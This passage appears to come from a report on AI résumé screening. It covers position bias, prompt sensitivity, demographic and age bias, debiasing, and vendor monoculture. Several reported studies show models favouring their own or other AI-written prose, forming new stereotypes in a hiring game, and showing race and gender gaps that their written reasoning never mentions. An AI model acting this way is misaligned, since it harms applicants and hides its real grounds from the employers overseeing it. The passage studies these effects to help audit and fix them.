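When a prompt contains several résumés, their order can affect which applicant wins, an effect called position bias. Most language models process text from beginning to end, so they can take the first résumé into account when processing the second, but not the reverse. This makes an order effect possible, but it isn't enough to predict which applicant will benefit, and the evidence on that point is contradictory.

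In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of closely matched résumés for 70 occupations and asked which applicant was better. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time. All except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leaned towards the first applicant; it leaned towards the second. If the better résumé was equally likely to be in either place, reversing the order would have changed the winner in at least 27% of pairs (63.5 − 36.5). Labels also had a small effect. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time.

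Roy and colleagues found the opposite. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time, though some of the remaining answers may have been ties, which the prompt allowed. The researchers also asked the models to choose from four résumés, in all 24 possible orders. The strongest applicant was most likely to be chosen when listed last, and less likely the closer she was to the top.

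The studies may disagree for several reasons. Rozado used older models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and made them choose between applicants with nearly equal qualifications. Roy and colleagues used newer open-weight models on applicants with a known difference in qualifications. The prompts also differed, and neither study tested which of these differences reverses the effect.

Other studies found a bias towards options near the front of the list. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank applications four at a time. The application listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, equivalent to moving up one place in every nine rankings. This effect is much smaller than in the other two studies, perhaps because the models were better or because many of the applications differed clearly in quality.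 The bias may be stronger in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not test hiring, most models' answers clustered near the front of lists of 160 options. This also happened when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the numbering was not the cause.

An employer therefore can't correct for position bias by giving a few extra points to whoever comes second, because the same adjustment could make the bias worse with another model. Any fixed order is also risky. If the software always lists applicants alphabetically, position bias will help or hurt the same surnames for every job opening.

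### A new prompt or a new model

The model computes its answer from both the instructions and the résumé, so rewording either one can change the verdict. Chen and Xiao saw large effects when they switched from plain text to the message format that each chat model had learned in training. Llama 3.1's validity rose from 0.622 to 0.781, and its flip rate fell from 35.7% to 29.6%. Gemma 2's validity doubled from 0.287 to 0.576, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

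Castleman and colleagues tried three wordings on larger models and got similar overall results with each, but the verdicts on individual applicants could still have differed. If a model judges 90% of pairs correctly under each of two wordings, it could be making the same mistakes both times, or entirely different ones, in which case its verdict changes in 20% of pairs.

Switching models can have bigger effects. Webster found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the faster version from the same company. Slower versions were usually harsher than faster ones, but Mistral's was more generous. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compares three OpenAI models that judged the same résumés, and at least one disagreed with the others on 39% of them. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than its successor, GPT-5.2, so an employer who upgraded and kept the old cutoff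 would probably have rejected more people.

Vendors such as Employ don't generally announce these changes, so applicants and even employers may not hear about them. Employers need to know when the screener has been updated and retest it each time.

### Recruiters disagree too

An unstable AI screener might still be an improvement if human recruiters were less consistent. Webster had three recruiters, with an average of 18 years' experience, score his three main résumés. Their scores varied, but all three recruiters ranked the résumés in the same order. The ranking was easy because the average scores were far apart, at 76, 55 and 33. Roy and colleagues showed experts much closer pairs, and about one judgment in five went against the intended order. At the company Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, an applicant's chances depended partly on whether she happened to get a strict recruiter.

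These are all disagreements between people. None of the three studies gave one person the same résumé twice, so they don't show whether a recruiter is more or less consistent than a model from one day to the next. An employer can measure software's inconsistency in an afternoon by running it again on the same résumés, but this is harder to do with a recruiter, who might remember them.

### What employers can do about it

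The simplest remedy for position bias is to score each résumé in its own prompt. For 2,400 applicants, this takes 2,400 requests to the model, while comparing every possible pair would take about 2.9 million. Sorting methods need far fewer comparisons, but they rely on consistent answers. As Castleman and colleagues point out, if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no top applicant. Separate scoring doesn't solve the other three problems, though, and Chen and Xiao's high flip rates all came from résumés that the models had scored separately.

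Employers who still want to compare applicants in pairs can run each pair in both orders and accept the result only if the same applicant wins both times. This takes twice as many requests and leaves some pairs undecided, at least 27% of all pairs for models like those in Rozado's study. Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, since ten résumés can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method from earlier research that repeats the request with the list in a few random orders, which can substantially reduce the bias.

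Averaging several runs reduces run-to-run noise. The average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √n, so the applicant who averages 72 would fail 34% of the time with one run, 21% with four and about 5% with 16. Sixteen runs cost 16 times as much as one. Averaging also can't remove a consistent preference, such as a model taking four points off every résumé written in paragraphs, because it affects every run.

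Employers who run their own models can instead make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines got identical text from 1,000 runs by making the order of additions independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this slowed the system by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. Repeatable output makes it easier to reconstruct a disputed decision, but it doesn't make the decision any better, because if the backend applicant's one score happens to be 69, she will get 69 every time.

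The remaining option is to have a person decide the close cases. Castleman and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions a model should abstain when it is unsure, because the extra work of a human review is easier to accept than the rejection of a qualified person. When a model scores applicants, the employer can set a band around the cutoff and have a person review everyone in it. Applicants above the cutoff go to a recruiter anyway, so an employer who mainly wants to avoid wrongful rejections needs the band only below it. If a person reads every résumé that scores between 60 and 70, the chance that the software alone will reject the applicant who averages 72 is less than 1%.

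The time this review takes depends on how many applicants score in that range. If 600 of the 2,400 do, reading their résumés for one minute each takes ten hours, twice the time the recruiter in the earlier example had for the whole pool. An employer can often narrow the band by first measuring how much the scores vary. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, a band from 66 to 70 would protect her at least as well.

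## Race, gender, writing style and other traits that should not count

Most résumés start with the applicant's name, which often reveals gender and hints at race. In a name-substitution test, researchers put different names on the same résumé to see whether the model's decision changes. Only the name differs, so a consistent gap in results, such as one between men's and women's names, must come from the names.

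Economists were testing employers for racial bias long before language models existed. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. About 9.7% of those with typically white names got a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a smaller gap. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports that gap as 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports it as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. These gaps are useful benchmarks for AI screening, because a biased screener could still be less biased than the recruiters it replaces.

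### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Nobody can repeat the past screening of real applicants with their names swapped, so the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 1,200 men and 1,200 women apply for the backend job, and the screener advances 120 men (10%) and 90 women (7.5%). The impact ratio for women is 7.5 ÷ 10 = 0.75.

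Guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. They treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method rejects one group disproportionately. This is a rule of thumb, so the agencies can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and they can disregard a larger one based on very few people.

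A common significance test compares the gap with the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate, 8.75% in this example. That gives z = 0.025 ÷ 0.0115 ≈ 2.2. If the screener treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

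The ratio and the test can give different results. If the employer had a tenth as many applicants and advanced 12 men and 9 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. With 24,000 men and 24,000 women and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, but z is 4.4, far beyond what chance would explain.

Neither number accounts for qualifications. The ratio might be low because more of the men knew SQL. A screener could also have a ratio of 1 while rejecting qualified women and advancing the same number of unqualified ones. New York City makes some employers publish impact ratios, but showing whether a screener treats equally qualified people differently requires a name-substitution test.

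### What a résumé reveals without a name

Some vendors, such as Employ, remove identifying details before the model reads the résumé. This helps only partly, because other details carry the same information. A graduation year indicates an applicant's approximate age. Colleges, clubs, awards, career breaks and even wording can suggest race or gender.

Several weak clues can together strongly indicate an applicant's gender. Suppose half the applicants are women, and a résumé contains three independent clues, each twice as common among women as among men. The odds that the applicant is a woman are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. A language model doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly, because it has learned from enormous amounts of text which details tend to occur together. Its internal representation of a résumé can reflect the applicant's probable gender even if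 its output never mentions gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models respond to a college affiliation that suggests an applicant's race. They added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. A college also signals prestige and location, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race, but a later part of the same study makes it likely.

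### From Amazon's tool to today's models

The best-known case of a screener picking up such clues is Amazon's. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had started building a program in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it ignore those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find others, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. According to Reuters, Amazon never based a hiring decision on the program alone.

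In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models that matched résumés to jobs by similarity. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. The 85% figure, which news reports often repeat, is the share of tests that found a statistically significant gap of any size in favour of white-associated names, not the share of places that went to white applicants.

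Tests of chat models, which write a verdict instead of measuring similarity, have mostly given different results. A large experiment in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) added names that signalled race and gender to randomly assembled résumés. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, résumés with women's names scored higher and those with Black men's names scored lower when qualifications were comparable. Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps as mild, at 1–2%.

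Rozado found a preference for women in all 22 models he tested. Each model compared two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then compared them again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They favored women in all 70 occupations, though the difference for carpenters was small enough to be chance. When Rozado added a line stating each applicant's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9%. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a name slightly helped applicants of either gender.

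Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test, using about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advert, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name, and asked 14 models to answer in one word whether each applicant should advance to a phone screen.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether it could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both applicants got the same verdict:

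χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this number above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the preference is beyond serious doubt.

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. This table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
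|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but the study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. Most of the newer models' race gaps are smaller than the gap among human employers and run in the opposite direction, but an applicant who loses out because of her name is still wronged.

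In the newest of these tests, from India, Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other surnames. On average they found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but some individual gaps were large. GPT-OSS-120B gave one version of the backend résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which does not. In another case, the applicant with the protected-group surname scored 23 points higher.

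The researchers found these examples by searching the results afterwards, and a search through thousands of scores will always turn up some large gaps. Run-to-run noise may explain part of them. It makes little difference to the applicant whether her surname or chance lowered her score by 23 points, but it matters a lot to an employer, because averaging several runs reduces only the effect of chance.

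### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models, but even the same model can give conflicting results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 was significantly biased in every industry tested. In Gao and colleagues' test, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men.

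The way the models were asked to decide probably explains much of the gap between men and women. When Rozado's models scored the same résumés one at a time, from 1 to 10, the difference was negligible. When a model has to choose between two nearly equal applicants, even a very slight preference can decide the result. In those choices, the models picked women 56.9% of the time and men 43.1%, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

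When models can declare a tie, bias can affect fewer decisions. Castleman and colleagues tested pairs of equally qualified résumés that contained hints of race and gender. The three strongest models called nearly all the software engineering pairs ties, so bias could have decided at most one in 20 of them. The order of the résumés can also influence a model's choice more than the trait being studied. The models Rozado tested preferred the first résumé so strongly that a study that always listed the man first would have appeared to show a strong preference for men.

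Names are also imperfect signals of race because they can suggest social class, and two studies with different lists of names may not be testing quite the same thing. Bone and colleagues used 500 names for each combination of race and gender to reduce the chance that a few unusual names would skew the result.

### Bias that came back with a realistic prompt

Earlier studies found that a model stopped favouring one group if the prompt included an instruction not to. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with simple prompts, then tested whether the instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

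Researchers used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. The main results are averages across all four instructions.

With the simple prompt, the race gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. A more detailed prompt added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With that prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

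Asking those last three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants brought it back. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and it reached 15 with some individual anti-bias instructions. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

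Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The cause remains unclear. Meta's description includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but Karvonen and Marks got gaps of similar size after deleting those phrases. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Comparing models with human employers by percentage-point gaps is misleading, because the employers in studies called back few people of any race. If a model interviews 60% of one group and 48% of another, the gap is twelve points, compared with two or three in the studies of employers. The model's impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.8. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback rates were 6.5% and 9.7%, so the ratio was 0.67, which is worse.

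The study is limited because it used résumés from one field, its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the reassuring results from newer models, because Gao and colleagues gave those models the company's name and the job's location but no description of the company's culture and no instruction to be selective. GPT-5.4 mini might behave just as well with an employer's full prompt, but that needs testing. An employer that relies on an instruction to disregard race and gender, as Employ does, should run name-substitution tests with the exact prompt it uses for real applicants.

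### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the model processes the résumé. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, and the researchers looked for the directions for race and gender.

For race, they gave the model short invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives the direction u, a list with a length of 1. They then found the neutral value b, halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model reads a résumé, software replaces each list of activations v with

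v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. For example, suppose u is (1, 0) and the two groups average 3 and 1 along it, so b is 2. An activation of (2.8, 5) then becomes (2, 5). The edit moves every résumé to the same neutral point along the race direction and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every token.

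This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also removed most of the gap between the colleges, even though the researchers had calculated the race direction from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This is good evidence that the models had been treating Howard and Morehouse partly as a sign of race.

The edit slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B to 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still picks the better-qualified applicant, so an employer would need to test that separately. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a vendor running an open model has but an employer sending résumés to GPT-4o does not.

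### Age and disability

Researchers have studied age much less than race and gender, but the evidence points to a more familiar kind of discrimination, against older applicants. Bone and colleagues gave ten open models pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which one to call back. They varied one applicant's graduation date to imply an age either under 35 or over 45. All ten models were less likely to choose the older version, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

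The researchers also tested each model before post-training, the stage in which developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances by an average of 3.6 points, and lowered them in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Post-training also made the models' decisions depend more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and past job titles matched the job, so it seems to have improved the screening while making it more ageist.

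The study changed the graduation date but not the work history. A short list of jobs looks normal for someone five years out of college but thin for someone 25 years out, so a model might react to that instead of to age. The study also used brief profiles rather than full résumés.

Employers also discriminate by age. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) used more than 40,000 applications and found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, and much less against older men. Newer models have mostly stopped reproducing employers' preference for white applicants, but they may well reproduce, or even add to, the preference for younger ones.

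The evidence on disability is thinner. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of one long academic résumé. The enhanced version added a disability-related award, scholarship, panel talk and membership, so it should have ranked first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 trials. When the researchers told a customised version of GPT-4 to avoid prejudice against disabled people, the enhanced résumé ranked first in 37 of 60.

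The test used one person's résumé and a model that is now several generations old. For comparison, Ameri and colleagues (2018), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, sent employers applications for accounting jobs and got 26% fewer expressions of interest when the cover letter disclosed a disability. Listing a disability scholarship is therefore a risk whether a model or a person reads the résumé, but leaving it out means losing credit for an achievement.

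### A preference for AI-written prose

Language models also have preferences that ordinary discrimination tests don't cover. One is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. This matters because many applicants now use AI to write their résumés, and some will use the same model as the employer.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 real résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools became common. They had several models rewrite the opening summary, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the one it judged stronger.

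Bias here is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the person's. After statistical adjustment for writing quality, the bias in the five larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. A bias of 82% means that a model picks its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Smaller models had much weaker preferences, such as 28% for Mistral 7B, and the smallest had none.

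AI-written summaries may be better than human-written ones, and adjusting for things like length and tone can't fully rule this out, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human-written ones.

Most of this "self-preference" seems to be a bias toward AI prose in general. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the bias mostly shrank or vanished. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself over GPT-4o by only 12%, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When quality was measured by human judgments, none of the three models tested showed a significant preference for itself over another model. If so, using any good model matters more than guessing which one the employer has.

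To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five applicants, entered once with their original summary and once with the screening model's own version, and the model picked four of the ten entries. Entries with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, and the gaps were largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The models saw only the summaries. In real pools, the effect would probably be smaller because differences in work history could outweigh style and many applicants now use AI.

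People also reward polished writing. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and others in which writing software improved applicants' résumés and got more applicants hired. A preference for polished writing becomes a problem when it favours AI prose that a careful human reader would rank lower.

Two remedies reduced the bias in tests. Instructing the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote among the main model and two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, lowered it to between 23% and 30% for all three main models.

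Most of the vote's reduction in bias, from 82% to 30%, could come from added noise. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, GPT-4o's choice would win whenever at least one coin matched it, and the bias would fall by half, to 41%, without any improvement in judgment. In Chen and Xiao's tests, Llama 3.2 3B gave the stronger applicant the higher score only 55% of the time, so an employer that included it in a vote on real applicants might reduce the bias by making worse decisions.

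### Biases that a model picks up on the job

In July 2026, news outlets reported that AI models form new prejudices more readily than people do. The reports were based on an experiment that Wu, Liu and colleagues first published in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025). Yildirim described the experiment in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (2026).

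The experiment reuses a game that psychologists had already tested on people. The player fills 40 jobs in a fictional city, choosing each time between four applicants from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but a player who sees a Tufa succeed as a doctor tends to keep hiring Tufa doctors, and never finds out that a Weki was just as likely to succeed.

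The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how strongly each group ended up in particular ones:

Stratification = 2 − the average over groups of H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job class j. If a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, H is 2 and the group adds no stratification. If they all go to one class, H is 0 and stratification is 2, the maximum. Random hiring gives a stratification of about 0.25, because so few hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation. The groups ended up in different jobs each time, so the models weren't reacting to something in the invented names. Newer and larger models generally stratified more than their predecessors.

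The game exaggerates the danger. With a 90% success rate, a player loses nothing by sticking with whatever worked first, so the models' strategy was sensible under the rules. Stratification fell when the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, though not in every model. In a related game about resettling refugees, it also fell when the researchers gave the models each person's age and education, which is closer to reading a résumé. Telling models to be fair helped somewhat. The most reliable remedy was a bonus for hiring people from groups that the player had not yet tried in that kind of job, which brought stratification in nearly all the models below the level produced by random hiring.

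A screener that reads each résumé in a fresh prompt can't develop this kind of bias, because it gets no information about how earlier hires turned out. The risk is greater for an AI agent that keeps notes on past hires and uses them to choose the next ones. Li, Raymond and Bergman's second algorithm avoided a very similar problem because it was designed to send some unfamiliar applicants to interview.

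## When many employers use the same screening vendor

An applicant rejected by one employer can try another, which may value something the first one missed. This second chance helps less if both employers use the same vendor, because a screener that gave her a low score once may well do it again. When many employers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built in similar ways, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop.

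*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on deployed systems. The study covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened every application. It scored online games, not résumés, and didn't use language models, so the size of the racial gaps in its results can't be generalized to the screeners described so far. The way a shared vendor links employers' decisions, and the methods for measuring that link, apply more generally.

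Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as good examples, and random profiles from its database as the contrast. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. On average, about 42% of applications fell below the cutoff of 0.5 and were marked "do not recommend". Employers could ignore this, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection.

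### How pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had earlier published pooled figures that also looked fine.

American guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues checked every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

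| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions checked | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Running hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for significance. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions, or about 4 of the 82, should be false alarms.

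Pooled figures can look fine even when one position has a large disparity. Suppose a vendor screens for ten positions with equal numbers of Black and white applicants. It recommends 58% of white applicants for every position, and 55% of Black applicants for nine positions but only 30% for the tenth. The tenth position has an impact ratio of 0.52, but the pooled rates are 58% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91.

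Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives a different explanation, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs, and the two gaps cancel out when the positions are pooled. Such cancelling is possible, but the table suggests it was uncommon here, since very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling can also show adverse impact where there is none. If Black applicants more often apply for jobs that reject nearly everyone, the pooled ratio can fall below 0.8 even though every position treats the groups alike. New York City's official example of the calculation appears to merge positions and even employers, so an audit that follows it could miss adverse impact or report it falsely.

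Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to the 82 positions. Stanford HAI gives this figure as a share of applicants, but 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Most of those applications would have had the same result without the disparity. To match the most-recommended group, the models would have had to recommend another 11,513 applications from Black applicants (about 7% of all the applications Black applicants submitted) and another 29,320 from Asian applicants.

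The cause is unknown. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race, and that the employees whose results trained the models weren't very diverse. pymetrics tried to remove such gaps when it built each model, but a model that treats groups alike in its training data can still treat them differently when other people apply.

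The study doesn't measure how well any applicant would have done the job, so it can't show that the models were wrong or that an employer broke the law. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and many of the positions were outside the United States. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

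### Rejected from every position

Bommasani and colleagues use "systemic rejection" to mean that a person is screened out of every position she applies to. Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers compare the actual rate with the rate they would expect if each position decided independently. If two positions each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, 16% of the people who apply to both would be rejected by both (0.4 × 0.4). If both positions used the same model on the same data, 40% would be rejected by both.

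For people who each apply to k positions, the expected rate is

Expected rate = average over applicants of (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the shares of applicants recommended for each of the k positions a person chose. For every number of applications, the actual rate of rejection from all positions was higher than independent decisions would have produced. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 42% of applicants, that figure would have been about 3%.

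News reports repeat the figure that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The overall pattern is much more reliable because it is based on more than 500,000 people who applied at least twice. The researchers counted positions, not employers, so some of these people may have failed several times at one company.

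If employers all reject the same applicants more often than they would by deciding independently, their decisions overlap, but those decisions aren't necessarily wrong. For example, if 40% of applicants couldn't do the job and every employer recognised this, they would all correctly reject the same 40%.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed callbacks from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, in which the 108 companies did not share a single screening vendor. The share of applicants who got no callbacks closely matched the share expected if each company had decided independently. With two applications, for example, 58.2% of applicants got no callback from either, compared with an expected 57.7%. The researchers suggest that the extra overlap may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

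This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and made them about equally appealing. Employers had few real differences to agree on, so their decisions could look independent in that experiment even if they would all reject the same weak applicants from a real pool.

### Why the verdicts overlap

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one company. A person who applied to two companies using the same model could get the same score twice, but very few people did, so shared models explain little of the overlap.

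Shared data probably matters more. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once would have those results used in every application they made to a pymetrics employer during that time. The models were separate, but many seem to have given similar weight to the same features of play.

A small example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 20% of people play in a way that most models mark down, so each position rejects them 80% of the time, while it rejects everyone else 30% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 40%. But the share who fail at all four of four positions is

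0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 8.8%

If everyone had the same 40% risk, it would be 2.6%. Almost all of those who fail everywhere come from the 20%.

To test whether these people could have succeeded by applying elsewhere, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, which was possible because the models always give the same score for the same game results. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also drew positions at random for each person, using only models that shared at least one applicant with those the person had actually faced. The share of people who failed everywhere fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Passing the screener only gets an application to a recruiter.

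Several of the same researchers had predicted this kind of overlap in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that systems sharing components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. In their experiments, which did not involve hiring, shared training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results that depended on how developers had adapted it, so two vendors that build on the same language model won't necessarily reject the same people.

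### One good screener or many poor ones?

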